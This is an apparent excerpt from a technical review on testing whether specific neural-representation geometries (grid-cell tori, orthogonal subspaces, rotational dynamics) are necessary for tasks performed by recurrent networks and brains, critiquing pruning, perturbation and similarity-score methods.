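Path integration means tracking one's position from one's own movement, as when walking through a dark room. Many neuroscientists think mammals do this with grid cells, which are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

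A module could track a position p with three phases:

φ_j = 2π (k_j · p)/λ, for j = 1, 2, 3

Here λ is a fixed distance, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are unit vectors pointing at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. A movement Δp adds 2π (k_j · Δp)/λ to each phase, so velocity is enough to update the phases. If λ is 1 meter, moving 10 cm along k₁ adds 36 degrees to φ₁ and 18 degrees to φ₂. Because k₃ = k₂ − k₁, φ₃ always equals φ₂ − φ₁. Only two of the angles are therefore independent, so the states form a torus.

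A unit that responds to cos φ₁ is a band cell, active in parallel stripes across the floor. A unit that responds to cos φ₁ + cos φ₂ + cos φ₃ above some threshold is a grid cell, active in a hexagonal pattern. Ignoring the threshold, a rotation of state space can turn one pattern into the other without changing any distance between states. The population can therefore have the same toroidal geometry whether or not its individual units have hexagonal tuning.

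Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues found such a torus in rats (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022). They reduced each module's activity to six dimensions, the number needed for the cosines and sines of three phases. They grew a ball around every data point and recorded which holes in the merged shape lasted longest. A torus has one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity, and all six modules had these features while the rats foraged in an open box. The torus was still present in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Since a sleeping rat gets no sensory information about its position in the box, recurrent connections probably maintain the shape.

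These recordings don't show whether rats need the torus. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews evidence that lesions of the medial entorhinal cortex impair path integration, as do genetic changes that disrupt grid cells. But a lesion destroys every cell type in the region, so it can't isolate the contribution of a hexagonal pattern or a torus.

### Pruning a network that integrates paths

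An artificial network allows more selective damage. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained an RNN with 4,096 ReLU units to track its position in a square box. The network received its starting position and then only its velocity for 20 steps. Its output was its position, encoded by 512 simulated place cells, each most active near one location. The three training environments differed only in the place cells' preferred locations.

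The researchers identified grid cells with a standard grid score. The score is calculated by correlating a unit's spatial pattern with rotated copies of itself and subtracting the correlation at 90 degrees from the correlation at 60 degrees, so a hexagonal pattern scores highly. To find toroidal cells, they correlated each unit's activity map with copies of itself rotated through 360 angles, then grouped units with similar results into 18 clusters. Three clusters contained band-like cells, with stripes in directions about 60 degrees apart. The combined activity of these 604 units formed a torus in all three environments.

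Schøyen and colleagues compared them with the 604 units that had the highest grid scores. Only 56 units belonged to both groups, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance. The units with high grid scores did not form a torus or any other simple shape.

To prune a unit, the researchers set its incoming recurrent and velocity weights to zero. They pruned ten units at a time from one of the groups and measured the position error at step 20. Pruning units with high grid scores increased the error about as much as pruning random units, while pruning toroidal cells increased it much faster. After the researchers pruned 50 toroidal cells, the torus remained, although one of its holes was less distinct. After they pruned 200, the torus broke down and the network lost almost all ability to integrate paths, whereas pruning 200 random units left the torus intact.

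Schøyen and colleagues conclude that the torus carries out path integration. They have good evidence that this network relied on its toroidal cells, but random pruning is a lenient comparison. About 23% of the units were silent everywhere, so a random set of 200 includes, on average, about 47 silent units and only about 29 toroidal cells. A stricter control would remove non-toroidal units with activity and outgoing weights similar to those of the toroidal cells. Pruning also removes the cells along with the geometry. Losing 200 strongly active units changes the input to all the others, which could ruin both the torus and the accuracy without one causing the other. Distorting the torus while keeping every unit active would test whether accuracy depends on the torus itself.

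The units with high grid scores may still serve a different function. When the researchers pruned 100 of them, the position error stayed almost constant over the 20 steps. Faulty integration should make the error grow with every step, so the researchers suggest that these units help convert the network's state into place-cell activity. The emergence of grid cells during training doesn't show that they are necessary for solving the task optimally, although the researchers suggest it does. A feature can emerge reliably without being needed, and the pruning results are evidence against necessity.

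### Integrating paths without grid cells

Another network learned path integration without developing grid cells. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, trained an RNN with 500 recurrent units and 100 output units in six differently shaped environments. The network received velocity and an environment label, but not the starting position. A fixed decoder assigned each output unit a center, the average of all positions weighted by the unit's activity at each one. It then estimated the current position as the average of these centers, weighted by the units' current activity. The loss combined the squared position error with a penalty on recurrent activity.

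The network's average error leveled off at about 0.15 units, roughly the distance the network moved in two or three steps. This average includes the first steps of each path, before the network had received enough input to estimate its position. Its output units came to resemble place cells, and its most active recurrent units resembled border cells, which are active along walls. When the researchers added noise to the recurrent state midway through a path, activity returned to its usual pattern, so the network's map was fairly stable.

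This is a counterexample to the claim that path integration requires grid cells. It probably also shows that the task doesn't require a torus, because in a low-dimensional projection, the recurrent states for each environment took the shape of that environment.

The two networks had slightly different tasks, however. Schøyen and colleagues gave theirs a starting position and tested it over 20 steps. Pettersen and colleagues' network had to find its own position during paths of 500 steps, and walls helped because no path could cross them. Border-like units suit this task because each contact with a wall can correct accumulated errors. They would be of little use on an open plain. Phases on a torus would still track movement there, although the code would repeat at regular distances.

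### Grid cells from a constraint on distances

Some networks develop clear grid cells because their designers impose a further requirement, conformal isometry. It means that a small step of a given length moves the network's state by the same amount, wherever the step starts and whichever way it goes. In terms of the metric G, which records how far the state moves as each position coordinate changes, the requirement is

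G = s·I

at every position, where s is a constant and I is the identity matrix.

Several studies have combined this requirement with path integration. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022) reports hexagonal patterns and accurate path integration in nonlinear RNNs trained with it. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds the requirement into the network by rescaling the velocity input according to how fast the state would move in that direction. Hexagonal patterns appeared in every type of recurrent network it tested.

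Conformal isometry alone does not imply a hexagonal code. A network could use only two phases, with stripes at right angles, and represent each by its cosine and sine. Its metric would also be a multiple of the identity, so it would satisfy the requirement perfectly for very small steps. For longer steps, the distance its state moves depends on direction. When the step is a quarter of the stripe spacing, the state moves about 5% farther if the step is diagonal than if it is perpendicular to one set of stripes. With three phases at 60 degrees, the largest difference between directions is about 0.1%. A hexagonal code therefore preserves distances better over a useful range, but a square one may be good enough for a looser threshold.

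Grid cells can also satisfy the conformal isometry requirement without any path integration. In *Hexagons all the way down*, Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues (2025) started with idealized grid cells and adjusted only the shifts between their lattices. The measured departure from conformal isometry hardly fell with fewer than seven cells, but with seven it fell by about twelve orders of magnitude, and the shifts formed a hexagon with one cell in the center. Because the cells had hexagonal patterns from the start, this result shows that grid cells can form an accurate map of distances, but not that such a map needs grid cells.

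The pruning experiment and the network without grid cells both indicate that path integration doesn't require hexagonal units. One network relied on a torus, while another apparently solved the task without one. These findings are compatible and fall under the second row of the table. The studies of conformal isometry show what is enough to produce grid cells, but they don't show what grid cells are needed for.

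Studies still disagree about whether path integration itself encourages hexagonal patterns. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) describes a model that needed extra penalties to develop these patterns when it represented fixed positions, but not when an RNN updated those positions from movement. The paper attributes the difference to the need to integrate consistently over time. However, this model already placed positions on a torus and was trained for conformal isometry. Pettersen and colleagues' network integrated much longer paths without either constraint and developed no grid cells, so integration seems to encourage hexagonal patterns only in combination with other constraints. Testing both kinds of network on long paths that stay away from walls would show whether the torus has an advantage when the network can't use boundaries to correct errors.

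### Perturbing an inferred circuit

Pruning removes whole units, but most geometric features are spread over many units. Langdon and Engel intervened on directions instead, using the networks that judge either the color or the motion of a stimulus. They modeled the activity y of a 50-unit RNN as

y ≈ Qx

where x is the activity of a small circuit with eight nodes: two each for context, color, motion and choice. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, and each gives the pattern of RNN activity that corresponds to one node. They fitted Q and the small circuit's connections to the RNN's activity and outputs, without using its weights. The fitted circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity on held-out data.

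A good fit doesn't prove that the RNN works like the small circuit, so Langdon and Engel checked it in two ways. If the circuit is right, its connections should match QᵀWQ, which is the RNN's weight matrix expressed in terms of the eight patterns. The correlation between the two was 0.89. The second check was causal. To change the connection from node j to node i, they added a multiple of q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q. The added recurrent input is

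q_i (q_j · y)

so it is proportional to the activity of node j and pushes the state along the pattern for node i.

In the small circuit, the motion context inhibits the color nodes. When the researchers weakened this inhibition in the RNN, color began to influence its choices on trials where only motion mattered. Weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node made the RNN choose right less often when it was judging color. Both effects matched the small circuit's predictions, which is strong evidence that this RNN relied on the inferred connections.

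They also compared two ways of finding a direction that represents motion. A linear decoder found a direction along which motion was equally visible in both contexts, which made it look as if the network did not suppress irrelevant motion. But stimulating the RNN along this direction hardly affected its choices, while stimulation of the same size along the small circuit's motion direction clearly shifted them.

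This comparison is somewhat biased against the decoder, because the best direction for reading a variable often differs from the direction in which the variable changes the activity. In the earlier example with two values stored 30 degrees apart, the best readout for the first value points 60 degrees away from the direction that stores it. It would be fairer to stimulate the network with the average change in activity that motion causes. Still, the experiment shows that a direction can decode a variable well and yet be a poor choice for an intervention.

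To see how widely the mechanism is shared, Langdon and Engel trained 200 RNNs from different random weights and fitted small circuits to all of them. The solutions formed three clusters. Inhibition was uneven across stimulus nodes in two of them, but networks in every cluster suppressed the irrelevant stimulus. Ordinary training therefore consistently favors suppression. Testing whether the task requires suppression would mean training a network with suppression blocked.

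### Choosing weight components by their effect

An intervention can also overstate how much of a network is necessary for its task. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 100-unit RNNs to add up one of two inputs depending on context, or to generate sine waves. They split the trained recurrent weights into components and kept only the strongest. In one network trained on the context task, 88 of the 100 components were necessary to match the original performance, which they defined as at most four times the full network's error. Performance also changed abruptly with the number of components kept. Keeping 61 gave much worse results than keeping 60, because with 61 the network moved toward the wrong choice at the start of some trials.

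They then ranked directions by how much the network's next state would change without them. Removing a unit vector a from the output side of W gives

Ŵ = W − a aᵀW

When the network's firing rates are r, this removal changes the next state by an amount proportional to |a · W r|. The change is largest when a points along the recurrent input W r, and zero when a is perpendicular to it. Repeating the calculation at many states along the network's usual paths and combining the results therefore gives the main directions of the recurrent input, which Krause and colleagues call the operative dimensions.

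On average, 15 operative dimensions were enough to match the original performance on the context task, and 29 were enough for sine waves. Each reduced network is an RNN with low-rank weights, so neither task requires high rank. According to the derivation, so few directions suffice because more than 95% of the variance in activity lay in fewer than ten dimensions. The recurrent input therefore had few important directions too, even though W had many.

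The earlier finding that navigation at new speeds needed more than 128 weight components came from ranking the components by strength. Ranking them by effect might give a much smaller number. However, operative dimensions depend on the states at which the experimenter measures the effect. When Krause and colleagues used random states instead of states on the network's usual paths, the same number of dimensions worked much worse. Dimensions chosen from one context also performed poorly in the other. An experimenter studying the navigation networks would therefore have to include states from the new speeds, or the reduced network might work only in familiar conditions.

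### When activity outside the coding directions decides

The directions in neural activity that best distinguish an animal's choices may not be the ones along which a perturbation most easily changes its choice. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, studied mice that heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. They fitted their RNN to recordings of 7,884 neurons in a motor area of the cortex instead of training it with a task loss. They used one model unit per neuron and separate models for each hemisphere.

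The model used three coding dimensions, which best separated the tones, the upcoming choices and the licks, and its main version added seven residual dimensions perpendicular to these. Pushing the activity along the choice dimension early in the delay caused only a brief disturbance, and the model still reached its original choice. Pushing it along a few of the residual dimensions reversed the choice, although each of these accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variance. Pushes of similar size in random directions outside all ten dimensions had no effect.

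A small system shows how this can happen. Let x represent the choice and y a residual variable:

dx/dt = x − x³ − 5y and dy/dt = −y

Without y, the choice x has two stable values, 1 and −1. If x is 1 and a push lowers it to 0.5, x returns to 1. If a push instead raises y from 0 to 0.5, y soon decays, but first it drives x below zero, and x then continues to −1. As in the earlier two-unit memory example, the connection from y to x amplifies the push. The fitted models contained strong one-way interactions of this kind, which briefly amplified activity before it settled into one of two stable states.

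These results do not show that a network can do without the choice dimension. In the small system, x is the choice, even though it resists being pushed. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues likewise used activity along the choice dimension at the end of the delay to judge whether a decision had reversed. Pushing activity in a direction measures how sensitive the network is to change in that direction, while testing whether the network relies on that activity requires removing it and keeping it from returning. The choice dimension also became more sensitive later in the delay, so intervening at only one moment could be misleading.

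In the fitted models, disturbing the 20 to 30 neurons most aligned with an influential residual dimension reversed the model's choice, while the most choice-selective neurons recovered soon after being disturbed. An experiment on mice could test this prediction. The researchers note that earlier experiments that stimulated selected neurons in mice gave similar results.

### Graded edits and curved paths

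Most of these interventions remove or push activity without setting a geometric feature to a chosen value. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, set one such feature, the angle between two subspaces, in twelve pretrained image networks. They showed the networks black and white dots and found one subspace that represented the number of dots and another that represented the proportion of white ones. With the weights frozen, they smoothly deformed the activity to change the angle by −15 to +15 degrees, in steps of 5. This hardly changed how much the responses to different images overlapped. In a separate edit, they changed the overlap but not the angle.

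Changing the angle hardly affected how accurately newly fitted linear decoders could read the two quantities, while more overlap made them less accurate. A larger angle did reduce the damage to one quantity when Cho and colleagues deleted the other's subspace, but geometry nearly guarantees this. If each quantity lies along a single direction and the directions are θ apart, deleting one leaves a fraction sin θ of the other's signal, which is 71% at 45 degrees and 87% at 60. The experiment also measured only what external decoders could recover, so it doesn't show how the networks themselves use the angle.

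The same edit would be more informative in an RNN. In the two-angle memory task, an experimenter could change the angle between the two memory planes by a few degrees during the delay, run the network with its original weights until the response, and measure the error in each reported orientation. Repeating this with edits of different sizes would show whether errors grow steadily as the planes become less orthogonal or appear only beyond some angle.

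Another method moves a network's activity along a shape that the activity already forms. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activity for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They replaced the model's activity with points along this curve or along a straight line between two answers. The model's preferred answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but often jumped between non-adjacent days along the line.

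The curved paths kept the model's answers about 2.8 times closer to their normal pattern than straight paths did, by the researchers' measure, on average across four tasks. The researchers also worked backward to find activity that would make the answers change in the normal way. For weekdays, the activity they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did (R² = 0.77 against 0.42). The curve therefore matters for how the later layers respond, although straight lines also pass through states that the model rarely or never produces on its own.

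Wurgaft and colleagues also applied the method to a recurrent network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. But they steered the part that encodes each image before it reaches the recurrent units, so they did not test the geometry of the recurrent activity. Steering a memory network during its delay would test that geometry. On a ring of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line between two states 120 degrees apart has the correct intermediate angle but a radius of only 0.5. If the network's dynamics pull the activity back to the ring before the response, however, the straight and curved paths will produce the same answer. To find out whether the ring's shape matters, the experimenter would have to read the output immediately or hold the activity off the ring for several steps.

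## Separating the effect of geometry from side effects of the intervention

An experimenter can't change a network's geometry without changing something else. For example, a rank limit removes trainable weights, and an edit to a trained network may create states that never occurred in training. If performance falls, this side effect may be the cause. A convincing test therefore needs a control that reproduces the side effect but leaves the geometry unchanged.

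### Lost capacity and slower training

In a network of 100 units, a full recurrent weight matrix has 10,000 trainable parameters, while a rank-2 matrix built from four vectors has only 400. If the rank-2 network fails to learn the task, it may have too few dimensions or too few parameters. A useful control is a network in which each unit has trainable connections from four randomly chosen units. This network also has 400 recurrent parameters, but they can push the state in many more than two directions. If it learns the task, the rank-2 network probably didn't fail because it had too few parameters.

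A constraint may also slow learning without preventing it. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained 100-unit RNNs to remember a stimulus and respond only when one of three later stimuli matched it. Each unit represented one region of the brain's left hemisphere. In "vanilla" networks, every unit received the input and contributed to the output. In "masked" networks, only 14 units, representing visual regions, received the input, and 27 others produced the output.

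Vanilla networks approached their final accuracy after about 4,000 training epochs on average, and masked networks after about 21,000. Stopping at 10,000 epochs would have exaggerated the masks' harm to accuracy, but the masked networks' final accuracy was still lower, at 74% compared with 92% for vanilla networks.

The masks reduced the number of trainable input weights from 3,300 to 462, and they forced information to cross the recurrent connections before it could affect the output. Either change could have lowered the accuracy. The anatomical labels can't explain this gap, because nothing in the masked networks' training depends on where the regions are. The 14 "visual" units start out no different from any other 14.

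Testing several penalty strengths gives a further check, because performance should change with the measured feature if that feature is responsible for the harm. In the earlier example of two values stored at an angle, an adaptable readout has 1.33 times the minimum error variance at 60 degrees and 4 times at 30. If a penalty quadruples the error variance while the angle is still 60 degrees, most of the harm must come from something other than the angle.

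### A sham constraint in practice

Beyh and colleagues also trained masked networks with a penalty based on the brain's geometry. Here "geometry" means physical layout, that is, the distances between regions in the brain, and not the distances between activity states. The study therefore doesn't test representational geometry, but it shows how a sham constraint can work. The penalty was

λ[1 − r(W, S) + ‖W‖²/n]

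where r is the correlation between the recurrent weights W and a table S of how close each pair of regions is, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and n is the number of units. The first part of the penalty falls when nearby regions have stronger connections than distant ones. The ordinary masked networks had the same penalty on large weights but no term for layout.

The researchers then measured how much of the variance in brain scans fell within the five main directions of each network's activity. The scans came from 100 people performing a different memory task. Each network's score is the number of standard deviations by which it outperformed five random directions. Networks with the brain's layout scored 5.5 on average, while the vanilla and masked networks scored about zero.

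This comparison alone does not show that the brain's particular layout makes a network's activity brain-like. Activity in brain scans tends to be similar in neighboring regions, so any penalty that makes neighboring units behave alike might raise the score. To test this, Beyh and colleagues rotated the regions around a sphere and assigned each one to a new location. The new layouts kept much of the neighborhood structure but no longer matched the cortex. The researchers trained 1,000 new networks on 200 such layouts, using the same five combinations of initial weights, trials and noise for every layout.

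The sham networks scored 3.4 on average, so smoothness alone produced more than half of the original score. None of the 200 layouts matched the real one, which suggests the rest depends on the actual arrangement of the regions.

This sham is unusually well matched because permuting the regions only reorders the table S. If a weight matrix is reordered in the same way, it has the same penalty under the permuted table as the original matrix had under the original table. The task can become easier or harder only because the input and output units change position relative to each other.

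Networks with the brain's layout learned faster than ordinary masked networks, approaching their final accuracy of 76% after about 11,700 epochs, but the ordinary networks' final accuracy was similar. Comparing their learning speed with that of the sham networks would show whether the faster learning depends on the real layout or whether any smooth layout would produce it. The study also used only one penalty strength, λ = 0.002.

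A similar control could work for representational geometry. Suppose an experimenter penalizes orthogonality in the two-line memory task by pushing the memory planes toward each other. A sham penalty could instead push each plane toward a different fixed target, with the two targets chosen at random but orthogonal to each other. This also constrains where the memories lie, but it allows them to stay orthogonal. The two penalties might not be equally strong at the same λ, so the experimenter should adjust the sham until it moves the planes about as many degrees as the real penalty does.

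### Damage that also changes the geometry

An intervention that harms a network in general will often change its geometry too. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, claims that effective dimension causally affects accuracy in image classifiers. Yadav added noise to the last layer before the classifier in three networks that sort images into ten classes. As the noise increased, the participation ratio rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 between them. Projecting the activity onto its main principal components lowered the participation ratio and preserved accuracy. Yadav interprets the two results as causal evidence in both directions.

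Neither manipulation isolates geometry. Adding noise of equal size in every direction makes the variances more equal, which automatically raises the participation ratio. The noise also makes images harder to tell apart, which could lower accuracy regardless of dimension. Yadav found the same pattern with four kinds of noise, but this doesn't separate the two effects, because all four corrupt the activity.

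The effect sizes also count against the claim. The strongest noise raised ResNet18's participation ratio from 9.8 to 228.8 but lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet121, the participation ratio rose about 3 times as much, but accuracy fell about 50 times as much.

A better experiment would choose the directions of the noise. ResNet18's last layer has 512 units and feeds ten outputs, so the readout's null space has at least 502 dimensions. Noise confined to this null space would greatly increase the representation's dimension without changing any prediction, since only the readout comes after this layer. Noise in the other ten directions would corrupt the predictions but keep the representation's dimension low. In a recurrent network, this control is exact only at the last time step, since null-space activity can affect later outputs.

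The projection experiment has a different problem. Keeping nine of ResNet18's components changed its accuracy by only 0.05 points, but keeping eight lowered it by 3 points. A choice among ten classes depends on nine independent differences between their scores, so projecting onto eight directions probably removed information about the classes. The result at nine components shows that the network could do without the others, but it is not evidence that a lower dimension helps, because accuracy did not improve.

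Yadav also compared 52 trained classifiers. Those with a higher participation ratio in the last layer tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 after accounting for model size. This is the opposite of the relationship in the noise experiment, so the participation ratio alone is a poor guide to whether a representation is good.

General damage and a specific geometric effect should also produce different errors. In the earlier example with a fixed readout, narrowing the angle from 90 to 60 degrees adds an error equal to half of b. Damage unrelated to the angle would not be expected to produce an error that varies with b. In the two-line memory task, an experimenter could check whether the error in one reported orientation depends on the other orientation, as it should if the memories interfere.

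### Scores that miss the relevant activity

An experimenter may also misjudge whether an intervention imposed or removed a geometry, because the similarity score ignores the part of the geometry that matters for the task. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested several popular scores. They started with random noise and repeatedly changed it to make it more similar to neural recordings from monkeys, according to one score at a time. As the score rose, they checked how well a decoder could recover task variables from the artificial data.

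High scores did not guarantee that the data encoded these variables as well as the recordings did. In one dataset, monkeys judged either the color or the motion of a stimulus, depending on the context. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the overlap between two representational similarity matrices. CKA and unregularized linear regression scores both came close to their maximum of 1 while the decoder still recovered the context less accurately than it did from the recordings.

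CKA can miss a variable because it gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose a recording has two independent components with variances of 9 and 1, and a model reproduces only the first. Its CKA score is

9/√(9² + 1²) ≈ 0.994

The model has completely lost the second component, which may carry the context. Linear regression would give an R² of 0.90. A third score, angular Procrustes, rotates one dataset to fit the other and converts the remaining angle into a number between 0 and 1. It would give about 0.80.

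No single threshold works for all scores or datasets. Cloos and colleagues found that an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 might be good enough for one dataset, while another required more than 0.8. An experimenter can set a better threshold by deleting the variable of interest from the reference data and scoring what remains. In the example, a CKA score of 0.994 or lower could mean that the second component has been lost, so an imposed geometry would have to score higher. The experimenter should still decode every task variable separately.

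### The same function with a different representation

Even a perfect measure of geometry may say little about what a network computes because, as described earlier, a later layer can undo an invertible change to the hidden states. Suppose a two-layer linear network has to output its input unchanged. One solution sets both W₁ and W₂ to the identity matrix, so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce hidden states at right angles. Another solution uses

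W₁ = [1 3; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 −3; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The hidden states are now (1, 0) and (3, 1), only about 18 degrees apart. The second layer turns (3, 1) into (3 − 3, 1) = (0, 1), so the output is still correct. The same cancellation works for every input.

A decoder fitted to the first network would fail on the second, even though no information has disappeared. Braun and colleagues show this in simulations where a linear network's weights drift while its function stays the same, and a decoder fitted at the start soon becomes inaccurate. An experimenter therefore needs to refit the decoder after any intervention before concluding that a variable is gone.

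The two solutions do differ in how well they tolerate errors in their weights. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled random errors, the expected loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the inputs. For the two inputs in the example, this sum is 2 + 2 = 4 in the first network and 11 + 11 = 22 in the second. All the solutions that minimize the sum have the same representational similarity matrix, so noisy weights do favor a particular geometry. Noise in the inputs does not separate the two networks, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁. Performance on new data depends only on that product too.

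Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits. They changed the hidden representation without changing the output, for instance by adding units with no outgoing connections. Weight noise then damaged most of the altered networks more than the originals. A geometry that appears in every trained network may therefore arise because training favors robust weights, even if the function doesn't require that geometry. Adding weight noise to the networks in every arm of an experiment would help test this explanation.

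### The same path with different dynamics

In a recurrent network, the shape of the activity may matter less than the rule that determines how the state changes. Suppose one unit follows dx/dt = u, with a constant input u = 1, and another follows dx/dt = −x + u, with an input u = 1 + t. If both start at zero, both follow the path x = t. But the effect of a small push lasts indefinitely in the first unit and fades within a few time constants in the second, so only the first can hold a memory without further input.

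Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) developed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) in *Beyond Geometry* to detect such differences. Huang and colleagues used DSA to compare networks' fitted linear rules after the best possible rotation.

Ostrow and colleagues applied dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to three kinds of simulated decision network: one with two stable states, one with a line of stable states, and one that always returned to a single state. They chose the inputs so that the networks' average paths were indistinguishable. Comparing shapes could not separate the three kinds, but DSA separated them almost perfectly, because noise on individual trials revealed how each network responded to small disturbances.

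They also trained 240 networks of several architectures on the three-sign memory task. The shapes of the activity differed enough to identify a network's architecture, but the dynamics were nearly identical as measured by DSA. All these networks stored the signs in eight stable states. If an intervention changes the shape but leaves such a mechanism intact, successful performance provides little evidence about whether the task requires the mechanism.

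DSA can also give misleading results. Two systems have equivalent dynamics if relabeling the states of one turns it into the other. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that the correct relabeling may not correspond to any rotation of the fitted rules, and that some rotations correspond to no relabeling. DSA can therefore report a large distance between equivalent systems or a small distance between different ones. *InputDSA* points out that DSA also ignores inputs, so it may classify two similar systems as different because their inputs differ. Perturbing the network's state and measuring how it recovers is a more direct test, and is easy in an artificial network.

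### Rotations without recurrence

A shape in a network's activity may come from external inputs even when it looks like a product of the network's own dynamics. *BRAID* (2025), which presents a method for modeling neural recordings, warns that ignoring external inputs can make the inputs' dynamics look intrinsic to the brain. For example, activity in motor cortex rotates through state space during reaching, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that recurrent connections there generate the movement.

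Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, tested this interpretation with networks that controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received delayed feedback about joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity. In one task they had to bring the arm back after a push, and in another they had to reach for a target. Some networks were trained without recurrent connections, so their activity could change only when their inputs changed.

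These networks learned both tasks, and their activity still rotated. To measure the rotation, Kalidindi and colleagues fitted a linear rule that allowed only rotations:

| Signal | Fit in the push task (R²) | Fit in the reaching task (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer, with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Output layer, without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Joint angles and velocities, with recurrent connections | 0.39 | 0.35 |
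| Muscle activity, with recurrent connections | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The fits for networks without recurrent connections were significantly better than those for artificial data with the same smoothness and tuning. The rotation probably comes from the arm. If a joint's position follows −cos t during a movement, its velocity follows sin t, and plotting one against the other gives half a circle. The activity of a network that receives both signals can follow the same path.

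A third task supports this explanation. When the arm had to follow a target at constant speed, position and velocity no longer had this relationship. The rotational fit for the joints fell to 0.04, and the fit for the network's output layer fell to 0.13, with or without recurrent connections.

Feedback from the arm can't explain all the activity in motor cortex, because complex activity begins there 100 to 150 milliseconds before movement. Recurrence also helped the model, because networks without it varied more in how long they took to reach the target. We therefore can't tell from rotations alone how much of the activity comes from recurrence and how much from feedback. An experimenter could find out in a trained network by freezing the feedback halfway through a movement. If the rotation continues, the recurrent connections can sustain it.

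Inherited geometry also complicates a necessity test. Penalizing rotation would discourage the network from representing the arm's position and velocity together. If the network then failed to control the arm, the cause might be the loss of that information rather than the loss of rotation.

Recurrent connections don't automatically produce rotation either. Kay and colleagues found that networks could also succeed at the transitive inference task when training changed only their feedforward weights, but they did so without the rotation typical of fully trained networks.

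### From a model to a brain

Even a well-controlled result from an RNN may not apply to a brain, because a brain may need a geometry that the model can do without. For example, the two-layer network with hidden states 18 degrees apart works perfectly on a computer, which can hold its weights constant. Synapses fluctuate in strength, so a brain might need the more robust right-angled arrangement for the same task.

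Kalidindi and colleagues found a similar dependence on noise when they tested feedback. A network with no sensory feedback could learn to reach for targets, but when noise was added to the muscle commands, its final position errors were larger than those of a network with continuous feedback. A simulation without this noise would therefore hide the importance of feedback for a real arm.

A network that performs a task well may still be a poor model of the brain. The vanilla networks that Beyh and colleagues trained were the most accurate, but the networks with the brain's layout predicted brain activity much better. Most of this advantage did not depend on doing the task, since most of the activity patterns that helped predict brain activity also appeared when random noise replaced the task inputs. The layout may therefore help explain the form of brain activity without being necessary for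 this kind of memory.

Which model is judged most brain-like also depends on the score. When Cloos and colleagues compared trained RNNs with recordings from monkeys, different scores ranked the networks differently.

A brain may not need a geometry that a model needs. The model may have only one kind of unit or one route from input to output, while the brain can use other cells and pathways. To test whether a geometry helps with a biological condition, such as unreliable synapses, limited energy or a second task to learn later, researchers can add that condition to the model and repeat the necessity test. If networks without the geometry succeed before the addition and fail after it, while sham-constrained networks succeed both times, the geometry probably helps the model cope with the condition. Recordings would then have to show that the brain faces the same condition and uses the geometry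 to cope with it.
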